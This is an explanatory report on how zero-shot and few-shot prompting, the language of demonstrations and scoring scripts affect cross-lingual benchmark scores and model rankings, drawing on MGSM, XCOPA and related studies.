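# Zero-shot and few-shot prompting in cross-lingual evaluation of language models

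## What is in an evaluation prompt, and which parts of it have a language?

Zero-shot and few-shot prompting are two ways of giving a test question to a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. In zero-shot prompting, the tester gives only an instruction and the question. In few-shot prompting, the tester also includes a few worked examples, called demonstrations, before the question. Neither method changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Cross-lingual evaluation gives a model the same test in several languages and compares the scores, usually to learn how much worse the model performs in a language such as Swahili than in English.

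Whoever writes the prompt must choose a language for the demonstrations and for the rest of the wording around the question. A Swahili score therefore depends on how the question is asked as well as on the model's Swahili. The prompting regime is the full set of choices about how to ask (how many demonstrations, in which language, with what instruction).

### Building one prompt

The parts of an evaluation prompt are easy to see in MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), a widely used benchmark of school arithmetic problems. Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, paying professional translators to put 250 English problems into ten other languages, including Swahili. MGSM is a parallel benchmark, meaning that its items have the same content in every language. Here is an invented question in the same style: *Juma ana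 vitabu 12. Anampa dada yake vitabu 5, kisha ananunua vitabu 3. Ana vitabu vingapi sasa?* (Juma has 12 books. He gives his sister 5, then buys 3. How many does he have now?) The expected answer is 10.

In a Swahili test, the question is in Swahili by definition. The label words *Swali* ("question") and *Jibu* ("answer") go before and after it, and the model fills the space after *Jibu*. Shi and colleagues translated the label words along with the problems, so a German item opens with *Frage*. The prompt also has an instruction, such as "solve the problem step by step and end with a number", which can be in Swahili, English or any other language. The instruction, label words and layout make up the template, which stays the same from one question to the next.

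The question and answer in a demonstration can be in different languages. The answer often includes a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the final answer. In *Blessing of Multilinguality*, Tu, Xue and Shi (2025) used questions in the test language for their in-language demonstrations but kept the worked solutions in English, because earlier studies had found that models do better when they write in English.

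The expected answer may also have a language. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by using Arabic numerals in every language, so the answer 10 is written the same way in Swahili and Telugu. But when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the answer is a label word. In *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021) used "Yes", "No" and "Also" in English and "Sí", "No" and "Además" in Spanish.

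A prompt's layout can also lower a model's score. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2026) wrapped an English instruction around Swahili arithmetic problems and asked for the final number between two tags. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 68.0%, partly because it often put extra characters, such as a dollar sign, inside the tags and the strict scorer marked those answers wrong. An earlier benchmark had reported 78.8% for GPT-4o after choosing the best prompt for each model. The two figures are not directly comparable because the prompts and scoring differ, and neither should be taken as the model's level of Swahili arithmetic.

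The MGSM dataset leaves much of the prompt's language to the person running the test. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MGSM*, each language has 8 demonstrations and 250 test items. The text of a demonstration includes its label words, whereas a test item is only the question. Anyone who runs the test zero-shot has to supply the surrounding wording and choose its language, and current tools differ. The *MGSM* page of Inspect Evals, part of a UK government test suite, describes a separate step-by-step instruction for each language. EvalScope, another evaluation toolkit, uses English wording in both its zero-shot and few-shot templates. Which choice gives the fairer score is disputed, and Enomoto, Kim and colleagues (2025) address the question in *A Fair Comparison without Translationese*.

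### Five versions of the same prompt

The table shows the five setups that recur in this literature, with two demonstrations in each few-shot setup. All five start with the same English instruction, "solve the problem step by step and end with a number". The label words are in the same language as the text they label.

| Setup | Demonstrations | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | none | Swali: Juma ana vitabu 12. Anampa dada yake vitabu 5, kisha ananunua vitabu 3. Ana vitabu vingapi sasa? Jibu: |
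| In-language demonstrations | Swali: Asha ana maembe 4. Ananunua mengine 3. Ana maembe mangapi sasa? Jibu: 4 + 3 = 7. Jibu ni 7. / Swali: Sanduku moja lina mayai 6. Masanduku 2 yana mayai mangapi? Jibu: 2 × 6 = 12. Jibu ni 12. | Swali: Juma ana vitabu 12 … Jibu: |
| English demonstrations | Question: Asha has 4 mangoes. She buys 3 more. How many mangoes does she have now? Answer: 4 + 3 = 7. The answer is 7. / Question: One box holds 6 eggs. How many eggs do 2 boxes hold? Answer: 2 × 6 = 12. The answer is 12. | Swali: Juma ana vitabu 12 … Jibu: |
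| Mixed-language demonstrations | Pregunta: Asha tiene 4 mangos. Compra 3 más. ¿Cuántos mangos tiene ahora? Respuesta: 4 + 3 = 7. La respuesta es 7. / Frage: Eine Schachtel enthält 6 Eier. Wie viele Eier enthalten 2 Schachteln? Antwort: 2 × 6 = 12. Die Antwort ist 12. | Swali: Juma ana vitabu 12 … Jibu: |
| Translate-test | the two English demonstrations above | Question: Juma has 12 books. He gives his sister 5, then buys 3. How many books does he have now? Answer: |

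The demonstrations about mangoes and eggs are the same in every row of the table, and only their language changes. In their experiments on the parallel benchmarks, Tu and colleagues likewise drew the problem numbers once and reused them for every language. Otherwise, a Swahili prompt might have had more helpful examples than a prompt in another language.

Unlike the other setups, translate-test never shows the model any Swahili, so its score measures the translation system and the model's English together. That is reasonable to measure when building a product, but it is a poor guide to how well the model reads Swahili.

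Setups with the same name can differ considerably. "In-language" can mean a prompt with no English, as when Shi and colleagues had the model reason in the language of the question. It can also mean in-language examples inside an English template, or in-language questions with English solutions. The instruction language may also change along with the number of demonstrations. *DAGGER* (2026), a study of word problems in Bengali, has a five-demonstration prompt in Bengali and, for reasoning models, a zero-shot prompt with an English instruction. Comparing results from those two prompts would also mean comparing instruction languages.

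### The formula

All five versions fit one expression:

$$\hat{y} \sim p_\theta\big(y \mid I,\; t(x_1), v(y_1),\; \ldots,\; t(x_k), v(y_k),\; t(x_{\text{test}})\big)$$

Here $I$ is the instruction, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and answer of the $i$-th demonstration. The function $t$ puts an input into the template's layout and label words, and $v$ turns an answer into text, such as the digit 7, the word *Sí*, or a whole chain of thought. The model, with weights $\theta$, assigns a probability to every possible continuation $y$ of this text and samples its answer $\hat{y}$ from those probabilities. Many testers remove the randomness by taking the most probable next piece of text at each step. When $k = 0$ there are no demonstrations and the expression becomes $p_\theta(y \mid I, t(x_{\text{test}}))$, which is zero-shot prompting. A zero-shot prompt still has a language, because it contains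 the instruction and the label words.

The number of demonstrations, $k$, can also differ across languages. Shi and colleagues wanted to use six in every language, but the GPT-3 interface accepted at most 2,048 tokens (the word fragments into which a model cuts text), and some scripts break into far more tokens than English does. They used six demonstrations for English and Swahili, four for Japanese, and one each for Russian, Thai, Telugu and Bengali. They reported all of these GPT-3 results as few-shot.

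### A warning about "zero-shot cross-lingual"

"Zero-shot" has a second meaning that can mislead readers. In *MEGA*, Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues (2023) list a "zero-shot cross-lingual" strategy in which the prompt contains demonstrations in English, normally eight, and the test question is in another language. Shi and colleagues use the phrase in the same way. In this report, this strategy counts as few-shot prompting with English demonstrations.

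This use of "zero-shot" comes from an older practice, in which researchers trained a model further on English examples of a task and then tested it in other languages. "Zero" referred to the number of examples in the test language. Lin and colleagues instead write "0-shot" for a prompt with no demonstrations. Both senses occur in *MEGA*, which uses "zero-shot monolingual prompting" in a translation test for gender bias without mentioning examples. Two papers may therefore both report zero-shot Swahili scores when one model saw eight solved problems and the other saw none. Readers can tell the two apart only by checking $k$, the number of demonstrations in the prompt.

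### Base models, instruction-tuned models and how the practice began

Few-shot testing began with base models, which have learnt only to continue text. If the prompt is just an arithmetic question in Swahili, a base model may well continue with another question, because questions often follow one another in a page of exercises. Putting a few solved problems before the question makes an answer more likely. An instruction-tuned model, such as a chat assistant, has also been trained to follow instructions, so a plain request is usually enough.

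OpenAI's GPT-3 made few-shot prompting popular in 2020, mainly in English. The next year, Lin and colleagues at Meta extended it to many languages with XGLM, a family of four base models trained on text in 30 languages, the largest with 7.5 billion parameters. They tested each task with no demonstrations and with four, and averaged over five random draws of examples. The demonstrations were in the test language unless they stated otherwise. Their zero-shot prompts contained no instructions of the kind used today. For the sentence-judging task, the template had a gap to fill, roughly "*first sentence*, right? ___, *second sentence*", and the model's answer was the label word that made the completed text most probable.

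By the time of *MEGA*, the leading models followed instructions, and Ahuja and colleagues combined the two methods by giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models a written instruction plus demonstrations. They tested 16 datasets covering 70 languages, always with English templates. They chose each template by its score on English validation questions and then used it for every language, so any advantage from this tuning would go to English first. They acknowledged this choice as a compromise forced by cost.

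All these models have been superseded, but researchers still include demonstrations in prompts. *Best-of-L* (2025) gave eight in-language demonstrations to instruction-tuned models such as Llama 3.1 8B, citing the original MGSM recipe. It is less clear whether such models still need demonstrations. In *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024) found that a carefully written template often eliminated the benefit of demonstrations.

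Base models are still used as starting points for further training, and zero-shot scores can be misleading for that purpose. Lundin and colleagues tested AfriqueQwen-14B, a base model adapted to African languages from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. It solved 27.2% of the Swahili problems zero-shot, against 52.8% for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, which had not had that extra training. After the same fine-tuning on Swahili arithmetic, AfriqueQwen-14B solved 79.2% and Qwen3-14B 65.6%. The fine-tuning taught both arithmetic and the answer format, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the gains. But the low zero-shot score clearly did not measure how much useful Swahili the base model had learnt.

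### The language gap and the interaction

Write $s_r(A)$ for a model's score in language $A$ under prompting regime $r$. The language gap is the difference between two languages under one regime:

$$G_r(A,B) = s_r(A) - s_r(B)$$

In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B scored 98.4% in English and 91.9% in Swahili on the original version of the arithmetic problems, a gap of 6.5 points. The gap for the older Qwen 3 32B was 10.9 points.

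To find out whether demonstrations affect such a comparison, take the gain from demonstrations in one language and subtract the gain in the other. This is the shot-by-language interaction:

$$\big[s_k(A) - s_0(A)\big] - \big[s_k(B) - s_0(B)\big] = G_k(A,B) - G_0(A,B)$$

The right-hand side rearranges the same sum to show that the interaction is the amount by which the gap changes when the tester adds demonstrations. If the interaction is zero, demonstrations may raise both scores a great deal without changing the gap. Otherwise, the gap depends on the regime, and a statement such as "Swahili is 15 points behind" is incomplete without the regime.

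Lin and colleagues report results for both cases with the largest XGLM model. The task is XCOPA, in which the model chooses which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of a third, so guessing scores 50%. In the second row below, the Swahili questions have a machine-translated Swahili template.

| Template for the Swahili questions | English, 0 → 4 demonstrations | Swahili, 0 → 4 demonstrations | Gap, 0 → 4 | Interaction |
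|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69.0 → 73.2 | 54.0 → 58.2 | 15.0 → 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Swahili | 69.0 → 73.8 | 51.0 → 60.2 | 18.0 → 13.6 | −4.4 |

With the English template, demonstrations add 4.2 points in each language and the gap does not change. With the Swahili template, they add 4.8 points in English and 9.2 in Swahili, and the gap narrows by 4.4 points. These results are weak evidence because each language had only 100 questions and the zero-shot Swahili scores are close to guessing. The four-demonstration scores for the English questions also differ by 0.6 points between the two rows, even though both use the same English template. The figures still illustrate that the effect of demonstrations on the gap can depend on the language of the template, which many papers mention only in an appendix.

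The interaction also needs careful interpretation when scores are near 100%. A model that scores 98.4% in English and 91.9% in Swahili can gain at most 1.6 points in English but up to 8.1 in Swahili. If demonstrations raised both scores to 100%, the interaction would be −6.5, and the limited room for improvement in English would be enough to explain it.

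## Do demonstrations raise scores equally in every language?

Demonstrations can help in one language and hurt in another, even with the same model and task. The broadest evidence comes from *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, which tested five models on nine datasets covering 56 languages. The models, all since replaced by newer ones, were two base models (XGLM 7.5B and Meta's Llama 2 13B) and three chat models (Llama 2-Chat 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4).

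Each test question came with 0, 2, 4 or 8 demonstrations in its own language, inside an English template. The researchers drew the demonstrations at random and repeated the draw three times, except with GPT-4. For question answering, they used at most four demonstrations because longer prompts would not fit.

### Averages over languages

The table gives scores with no demonstrations and with four, averaged across languages. In the first four rows the model chooses from a fixed set of answers (classification), and in the last three it writes its own (generation).

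| Dataset and task | Llama 2 | Llama 2-Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 44.3 → 40.5 | 36.1 → 47.8 | 63.2 → 63.1 | 70.3 → 75.8 |
| PAWS-X: do two sentences mean the same? | 59.2 → 57.0 | 64.6 → 61.1 | 66.6 → 71.4 | 74.5 → 76.1 |
| XCOPA: which cause or effect is likelier? | 56.0 → 57.8 | 44.6 → 63.2 | 73.5 → 79.9 | 88.8 → 91.6 |
| AfriSenti: is a tweet positive, neutral or negative? | 32.7 → 43.1 | 31.2 → 43.6 | 53.3 → 52.5 | 58.5 → 62.4 |
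| XQuAD: answer a question from a passage | 15.3 → 31.1 | 18.8 → 38.9 | 45.3 → 68.2 | 44.0 → 73.2 |
| TyDiQA: answer a question from a passage | 16.8 → 34.8 | 20.3 → 40.0 | 48.5 → 64.8 | 47.0 → 72.8 |
| MAFAND: translate into English | 11.3 → 21.6 | 25.5 → 28.4 | 37.8 → 39.6 | 45.3 → 47.7 |

Demonstrations raised every model's scores on the generation tasks. Classification results were mixed. Llama 2 scored lower with demonstrations on XNLI and PAWS-X but more than 10 points higher on AfriSenti. Where demonstrations helped, most of the benefit came from the first two to four.

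The scoring method probably explains part of this pattern. For base models on classification tasks, the researchers took whichever permitted label the model gave the highest probability, so a badly formatted answer was impossible. Chat models had to write the label out, and a script then searched the reply for it. Llama 2-Chat scored 44.6% on XCOPA without demonstrations, which is worse than guessing, most likely because the script found no usable answer in some replies.

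Formatting matters even more in question answering. Answers are scored with F1, which measures word overlap between the reply and the reference answer and falls when the reply contains extra words. If the right answer is a single word and the model puts it in a ten-word sentence, F1 is about 0.18 instead of 1. Zero-shot prompts alone would have made GPT-3.5 look like the better model. Without demonstrations, it scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on both question-answering datasets, but with four demonstrations, GPT-4 led by 5 points on XQuAD and 8 on TyDiQA.

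On AfriSenti, XGLM and Llama 2 had the same zero-shot average, 32.71%, which suggests that both were choosing one label for almost every tweet. Demonstrations contain examples of the other labels and may just have led the models to use those labels too.

Three of the datasets cover regions that most benchmarks neglect. AfriSenti and MAFAND each include 14 languages and varieties used in Africa, and IndicXNLI includes 11 Indian languages. With demonstrations, GPT-4 gained 3.9 points on AfriSenti, 2.4 on MAFAND translation into English and 2.2 on IndicXNLI. GPT-3.5 lost 0.8 points on AfriSenti and gained less than 2 on each of the other two. These datasets have no matching English test, so the results cannot show whether demonstrations changed the gap between these languages and English.

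### When the gap moves

PAWS-X does include English, along with German, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. With four demonstrations, Llama 2 gained 2.3 points in Japanese and 1.3 in Korean and lost 10.3 in English. The shot-by-language interaction for English and Japanese is therefore

$$G_4(\text{en},\text{ja}) - G_0(\text{en},\text{ja}) = (-10.3) - (+2.3) = -12.6$$

Japanese gained 12.6 points relative to English with no change in the model, and more than four fifths of that shift came from the drop in the English score. The average across all seven languages fell by only 2.2 points, which does not reveal the shift. The researchers did not explain the drop in English.

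Liu, Koto and colleagues (2023), in *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?*, found something similar with proverbs. In their test, the model sees a short conversation that contains a proverb and chooses between two interpretations of it, so guessing scores 50%. The main experiments were zero-shot, but an appendix adds results with two and five demonstrations. These are the scores for Llama 2 13B:

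| Language | 0 demonstrations | 2 demonstrations | 5 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.7 | 74.9 | 64.2 |
| German | 68.3 | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| Russian | 62.8 | 60.8 | 55.6 |
| Indonesian | 57.5 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| Chinese | 53.6 | 55.4 | 54.9 |
| Bengali | 49.1 | 51.0 | 50.2 |
| English minus the mean of the other five | 20.4 | 18.8 | 11.0 |

Between two and five demonstrations, the gap between English and the other languages shrank from 18.8 to 11.0 points, yet no language improved. English fell by 10.7 points and the others by 2.9 on average. Chinese and Bengali were already close to guessing and had little left to lose, which is the same difficulty as limited room near 100%, at the other end of the scale. (The averages that Liu and colleagues print for the five languages do not match their own columns. The last row uses the columns, and the gap shrinks either way.)

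The result also depends on which language a tester compares with English. For German alone, the score was 10.4 points behind English with no demonstrations, 18.4 behind with two and 11.5 behind with five.

mT0, a multilingual model fine-tuned on many tasks, shows a similar shift at scores well above 50%, so closeness to guessing cannot be the whole explanation. Its English score dropped from 78.4% with two demonstrations to 68.5% with five, while its Chinese score dropped from 77.0% to 70.4%. Chinese went from 1.4 points behind English to 1.9 points ahead. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long prompts may have hurt performance. It may also matter that mT0 was fine-tuned on prompts without demonstrations. In *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, both mT0 and the related model BLOOMZ did worse whenever the prompt contained demonstrations.

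### Two hundred languages

*The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance* (Pokharel, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues, 2025) tested models in 204 languages, most of them absent from the models' documented training data. The models were XGLM, BLOOM and BLOOMZ, with about 560 million to 7.5 billion parameters, which were old and small even in 2025. In separate tasks, they sorted sentences into seven topics and translated them into English. The paper compared prompts with no demonstrations to prompts with two, though the topic task used two per topic, or fourteen in all.

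Demonstrations generally improved topic classification for the larger models. The exception was XGLM, which improved in languages from its training data and got worse in the rest, widening the gap between the two groups. Smaller models often did better without demonstrations. Adding them lowered scores more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so low-resource languages fell further behind with few-shot prompts than with zero-shot prompts.

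On translation, by contrast, XGLM and BLOOMZ did worse with two demonstrations, and only BLOOM improved. This is the reverse of the 2024 pattern, in which demonstrations helped with generation and had mixed effects on classification. In the 2024 results, XGLM's score on translation into English rose from 1.9 to 14.4 with four demonstrations.

The prompt templates are a plausible explanation for the disagreement. For translation, *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* gave base models only the source sentence followed by an equals sign, so without demonstrations nothing in the prompt asked for a translation. Pokharel and colleagues prompted their models to translate into English, so their demonstrations had less to add. The studies also used different datasets and measures of translation quality, so the templates may not explain all of the disagreement. BLOOMZ's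 developers had fine-tuned it on part of the translation dataset, which may have raised its zero-shot scores.

### Format or ability

A demonstration can help a model solve the task, or it can just show the model how to write the answer in a format the scoring script accepts. Only the first kind of help reveals much about how well the model handles a language.

*The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* tests whether models learn the task from demonstrations or only the format. It keeps the questions in the demonstrations but replaces the answers with random ones. These are labels from the permitted set in classification tasks and answers from elsewhere in the demonstration data in generation tasks. Wrong answers should lower scores substantially if models learn the task, but should work nearly as well as right ones if models learn only the format.

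Wrong labels made little difference in classification. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a random choice between two labels is right half the time. Question answering gives a clearer result, as in these XQuAD scores:

| Model | No demonstrations | Four with wrong answers | Four with right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (base) | 15.3 | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.3 | 62.7 | 68.2 |
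| GPT-4 | 44.0 | 63.6 | 73.2 |

Demonstrations with wrong answers gave GPT-3.5 about three quarters of the benefit of correct ones, and GPT-4 about two thirds, since they still showed that the answer should be a short phrase. Llama 2, a base model, did worse with wrong answers than with no demonstrations, presumably because it imitated the mismatch between question and answer.

The researchers next tried to get the same benefit without demonstrations. Chat models often opened with phrases like "Sure! I can help you with that" or added an explanation, which made their replies hard to score automatically, so the researchers added a line to the template. For question answering, the line told the model to take its answer directly from the passage and to give a single entity, name or number, not a sentence. They called these formatting-focused templates and tried them on the four datasets that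 had seemed to benefit most from demonstrations.

With this one change, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on question answering with no demonstrations than with four under the original template. Wrong answers in the demonstrations also no longer mattered for GPT-4, which scored 79.8 on XQuAD with wrong answers and 79.3 with right ones. Llama 2-Chat was less able to follow the instruction and still needed demonstrations on XQuAD in most languages, though not in Greek or Hindi. The new wording occasionally lowered scores, as it did for GPT-3.5 in Igbo and Mozambican Portuguese on AfriSenti. So an English formatting instruction does not replace demonstrations equally well in every language.

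The original template may have lowered zero-shot scores. For XCOPA and several other tasks, the published template contains an instruction to answer "in the same format as the examples below", and the appendix lists no separate zero-shot version. If the zero-shot runs used that wording, the prompt referred to examples it did not include.

Choosing the demonstrations closest in meaning to the test question did not reliably help either. Compared with random demonstrations, they raised GPT-3.5's score by 3.0 points on TyDiQA but lowered it by 2.1 on PAWS-X. On AfriSenti, they improved Llama 2's scores in most languages but lowered its Swahili score by 3.2 points.

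### A scoring error in English arithmetic

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether demonstrations still improve the reasoning of newer instruction-tuned models. They tested the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and Ministral-8B on two English benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. GSM8K contains the school arithmetic problems from which MGSM was translated, while MATH has harder competition problems. At first, demonstrations seemed to raise GSM8K scores considerably.

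Much of that help came from how the replies were scored. The instruction asked the model to put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command, but the scoring script took the last number in the reply as the answer. If a model boxed the correct answer, 10, and then added "so Juma has 5 more than before", the script would take 5 as the answer and mark the reply wrong. The demonstrations ended with "So the answer is" and a number, which led models to end their replies with the answer, as the script required.

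When Cheng and colleagues changed the scoring script to read the boxed number, zero-shot prompting beat every other setup. This comparison was uneven because they had corrected the scoring only for zero-shot replies. In later experiments, they corrected it for all setups and tried seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations. For the stronger models, these mostly matched zero-shot prompting or scored below it. Worked solutions by the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max made better demonstrations than the traditional ones, but they rarely beat zero-shot prompting.

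They also blanked out parts of the demonstrations, still using the original script. Scores fell as they removed the questions and then the worked solutions, but keeping only the closing phrase "So the answer is" preserved some of the benefit. When they removed that phrase too, scores returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level. This is strong evidence that these models mainly learned a format from the demonstrations.

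A model can get similar scores with and without demonstrations while answering different questions correctly. Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K scores with zero and eight demonstrations differed by one question out of 1,319. Yet demonstrations changed the outcome on 183 questions, with 92 going from wrong to right and 91 from right to wrong.

The weaker models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the first Qwen 7B, did solve more problems with demonstrations, even with corrected scoring. This suggests that the worked steps supplied reasoning these models could not produce alone. If a model is strong in English but weak in Yoruba, demonstrations might therefore improve its reasoning in Yoruba but only its formatting in English. Cheng and colleagues tested only English, so this is a conjecture.

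### The same error in other languages

A script that misreads some English answers may misread more answers in other languages. Write $a(L)$ for the share of questions that the model solves in language $L$, and $c_r(L)$ for the share of those correct answers that the script recognises under prompting regime $r$. If the script never accepts a wrong answer, the score is

$$s_r(L) = a(L) \times c_r(L)$$

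In an invented example, a model solves 90% of the problems in English and 80% in Bengali, with or without demonstrations, so the true gap is 10 points. Under zero-shot prompting, the scoring script recognises 95% of the correct English answers and 75% of the correct Bengali ones. The scores are then 85.5% and 60.0%, a gap of 25.5 points. If demonstrations raise recognition to 99% and 97%, the scores become 89.1% and 77.6%, and the gap falls to 11.5 points. Demonstrations appear to have closed most of the gap, although the model solves the same problems as before.

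There are several ways for this to happen:

- **Numerals.** Bengali, Hindi and Arabic texts may use their own digits. A script that looks only for 0 to 9 finds nothing in ১০, the Bengali for 10.
- **Separators.** In German, 1.234 normally means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four. A script written for English reads it as a little over one.
- **Answer phrases.** A script may search for "The answer is", while the model writes *Jibu ni* in Swahili.
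- **Label words.** If the script expects "True" and the model answers *Kweli*, the Swahili word for "true", a correct judgement counts as an error.

In-language demonstrations can reduce all four problems because they contain the digits, phrases and labels that the scoring script accepts. A precise instruction or a scoring script that accepts more answer formats can do the same.

There is little direct evidence. In Lundin and colleagues' Swahili test, GPT-4o lost marks for a stray dollar sign inside the answer tags, so such scoring errors do occur outside English. *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* also reports replies that a person would have accepted but the automatic scoring did not. It does not count these by language, so its results cannot show how much of any language gap came from scoring.

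### Comparisons from 2026

Two comparisons from 2026 found little difference between zero-shot and few-shot prompts, but neither is a strong test of current models on ordinary benchmarks. In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) trained small base models from scratch on eight languages to compare ways of writing text, such as the original script and a Latin transcription. They tested each model with 0, 1, 2 and 4 demonstrations on choosing the right ending for a story in English, Spanish, Russian and Hindi, and on the Tamil part of XCOPA. Demonstrations brought little reliable improvement in any of the five languages.

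The gaps between languages still changed when demonstrations were added. For the largest model trained on ordinary text, with about a billion parameters, English led Hindi by 0.8 points with no demonstrations and by 4.6 with four. For the medium-sized model, the lead shrank from 3.4 points to 1.0. Chance is a likely explanation for these opposite changes, especially as most scores were between 50% and 60% on questions with two options. Zhang and colleagues' models are also far smaller than the assistants that people use.

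Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, tested much stronger models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Max) on how they interpret "this" and "that" in English and Chinese. In a typical question, two people stand at opposite ends of a table that holds three plates of fruit. One says "Eat that plate of fruit", and the model must say which plates are left. The questions have no single right answer, so the researchers compared the spread of the models' answers with that of native speakers' answers.

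In one study, researchers tried five kinds of prompt on 20 questions before the main experiment, including a plain zero-shot prompt and one with a single worked example. They ran each question three times and concluded that the differences between prompts were small, inconsistent and within normal variation between runs. They used zero-shot prompts for the rest of the study, partly because their human participants had answered without examples.

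Wang and colleagues' figures do not rule out larger effects in particular languages. Under the plain zero-shot prompt, Qwen3 Max chose "All of the above", an option people almost never chose, in 28 of 60 replies in English and 14 of 60 in Chinese. With one worked example, it chose that option 21 times in each language. The difference of 23 percentage points disappeared, but with only 20 distinct questions, this could easily have been due to chance in the sample. The test also cannot show whether examples change accuracy, because its questions have no correct answers.

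## How much does the language of the demonstrations change a comparison?

Changing the language of the demonstrations, while keeping their number and content the same, can change a model's score by more than ten points and put a different model ahead. But the effect varies widely between models, and a later rerun did not reproduce the clearest example of a changed ranking.

### Same examples, different languages

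Tu and colleagues ran the most controlled test, with six demonstrations per question. They compared versions of the same six in English, in the question's own language, in one other high-resource language such as Chinese or French, and in a mix, with each demonstration's language drawn at random from the high-resource ones. The instruction was always in English, while the label words matched the language of the surrounding text.

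They used MGSM, XCOPA and XL-WiC, in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. XL-WiC is not parallel, because each language needs its own ambiguous words. The eight models, all since superseded, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers counted a language as high-resource if it was among the 20 most common in the training data of Meta's Llama 2 or Google's PaLM. That left Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai as MGSM's low-resource languages.

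Tu and colleagues tested eight models on three datasets, which gives 24 comparisons of average scores on low-resource languages. Mixed-language demonstrations beat English ones in 18 of them. Tu and colleagues write that in-language demonstrations beat mixed ones in 22 of 24, but the averages in their tables show a win in all 24. The figure of 22 matches the number of comparisons in which in-language demonstrations beat English ones. Both exceptions are on MGSM, where Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini scored higher with English demonstrations by margins small enough to be due to chance.

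The size of the effect varies between models, which a count of wins does not show. On MGSM, switching from English to in-language demonstrations raised the average score on low-resource languages by 11.7 points for Qwen2 7B but by only 0.9 points for its successor, Qwen2.5 7B.

Demonstrations in a single foreign language often helped too. Chinese demonstrations beat English ones about as often as mixed-language demonstrations did, even for test languages that share no script with Chinese. But mixed-language demonstrations scored higher than Chinese ones in 14 of the 21 comparisons that Tu and colleagues counted. English, the usual default, was therefore a poor choice for most of these models.

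### Two models change places

The table shows the six open models' average MGSM scores in low-resource languages. Mistral NeMo comes from the French company Mistral and Aya Expanse from the Canadian company Cohere.

| Model | English demonstrations | Mixed-language | In-language | Translate-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 60.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.4 | 59.5 | 60.3 | 63.4 |
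| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 | 66.0 | 68.5 | 60.0 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 57.0 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 43.7 | 47.5 | 55.4 | 61.8 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 29.4 | 30.1 | 32.6 | 60.1 |

Llama 3 8B comes first with English demonstrations, third with in-language ones and last under translate-test, where the questions are translated into English. Qwen2.5 leads Llama 3.1 by 2.3 points with English demonstrations, trails it by 8.2 with in-language ones and leads it by 3.4 under translate-test.

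Each average rests on 1,000 answers (250 questions in four languages), so the 2.3-point lead with English demonstrations could easily be chance. The 8.2-point lead with in-language demonstrations is much harder to explain that way. With in-language demonstrations, Llama 3.1 solved 183 questions that it had missed with English ones, and missed 69 that it had solved. For Qwen2.5, the corresponding numbers were 88 and 79, which is no clear change. These results suggest that the two models were about level with English demonstrations and that Llama 3.1 was ahead with in-language ones.

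The averages also hide large differences between languages:

| Language | Llama 3.1, English → in-language | Qwen2.5, English → in-language | Llama's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 52.4 → 67.2 | 75.2 → 75.2 | −22.8 → −8.0 |
| Swahili | 67.2 → 72.4 | 30.8 → 35.6 | +36.4 → +36.8 |
| Telugu | 39.6 → 58.0 | 48.8 → 46.0 | −9.2 → +12.0 |
| Thai | 69.2 → 76.4 | 82.8 → 84.4 | −13.6 → −8.0 |
| Average | 57.1 → 68.5 | 59.4 → 60.3 | −2.3 → +8.2 |

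The better model changes only in Telugu. Qwen2.5 is ahead in Bengali and Thai with either kind of demonstration, and Llama 3.1 is far ahead in Swahili with either. Without Swahili, Qwen2.5 would lead the average by 15.2 points with English demonstrations and by 1.3 with in-language ones. The language of the demonstrations moved the gap between the two averages by more than ten points with or without Swahili, but it changed which model led only when Swahili was included.

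### A rerun with the same models

Kirtane and Huang (2026) provide a partial check in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*. They adjusted the model's internal state to try to make English demonstrations work better, and compared this with ordinary English, mixed-language and in-language prompts. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on MGSM, XNLI and MSVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, again with six demonstrations and English solutions.

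The overall order was the same. On average across languages, in-language demonstrations beat mixed ones in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and English ones in eight. The gains over English were modest, ranging from −0.3 to 7.2 points with a mean of 3.3. These averages cover many high-resource languages, which may be one reason they are smaller than the gains Tu and colleagues found for low-resource languages.

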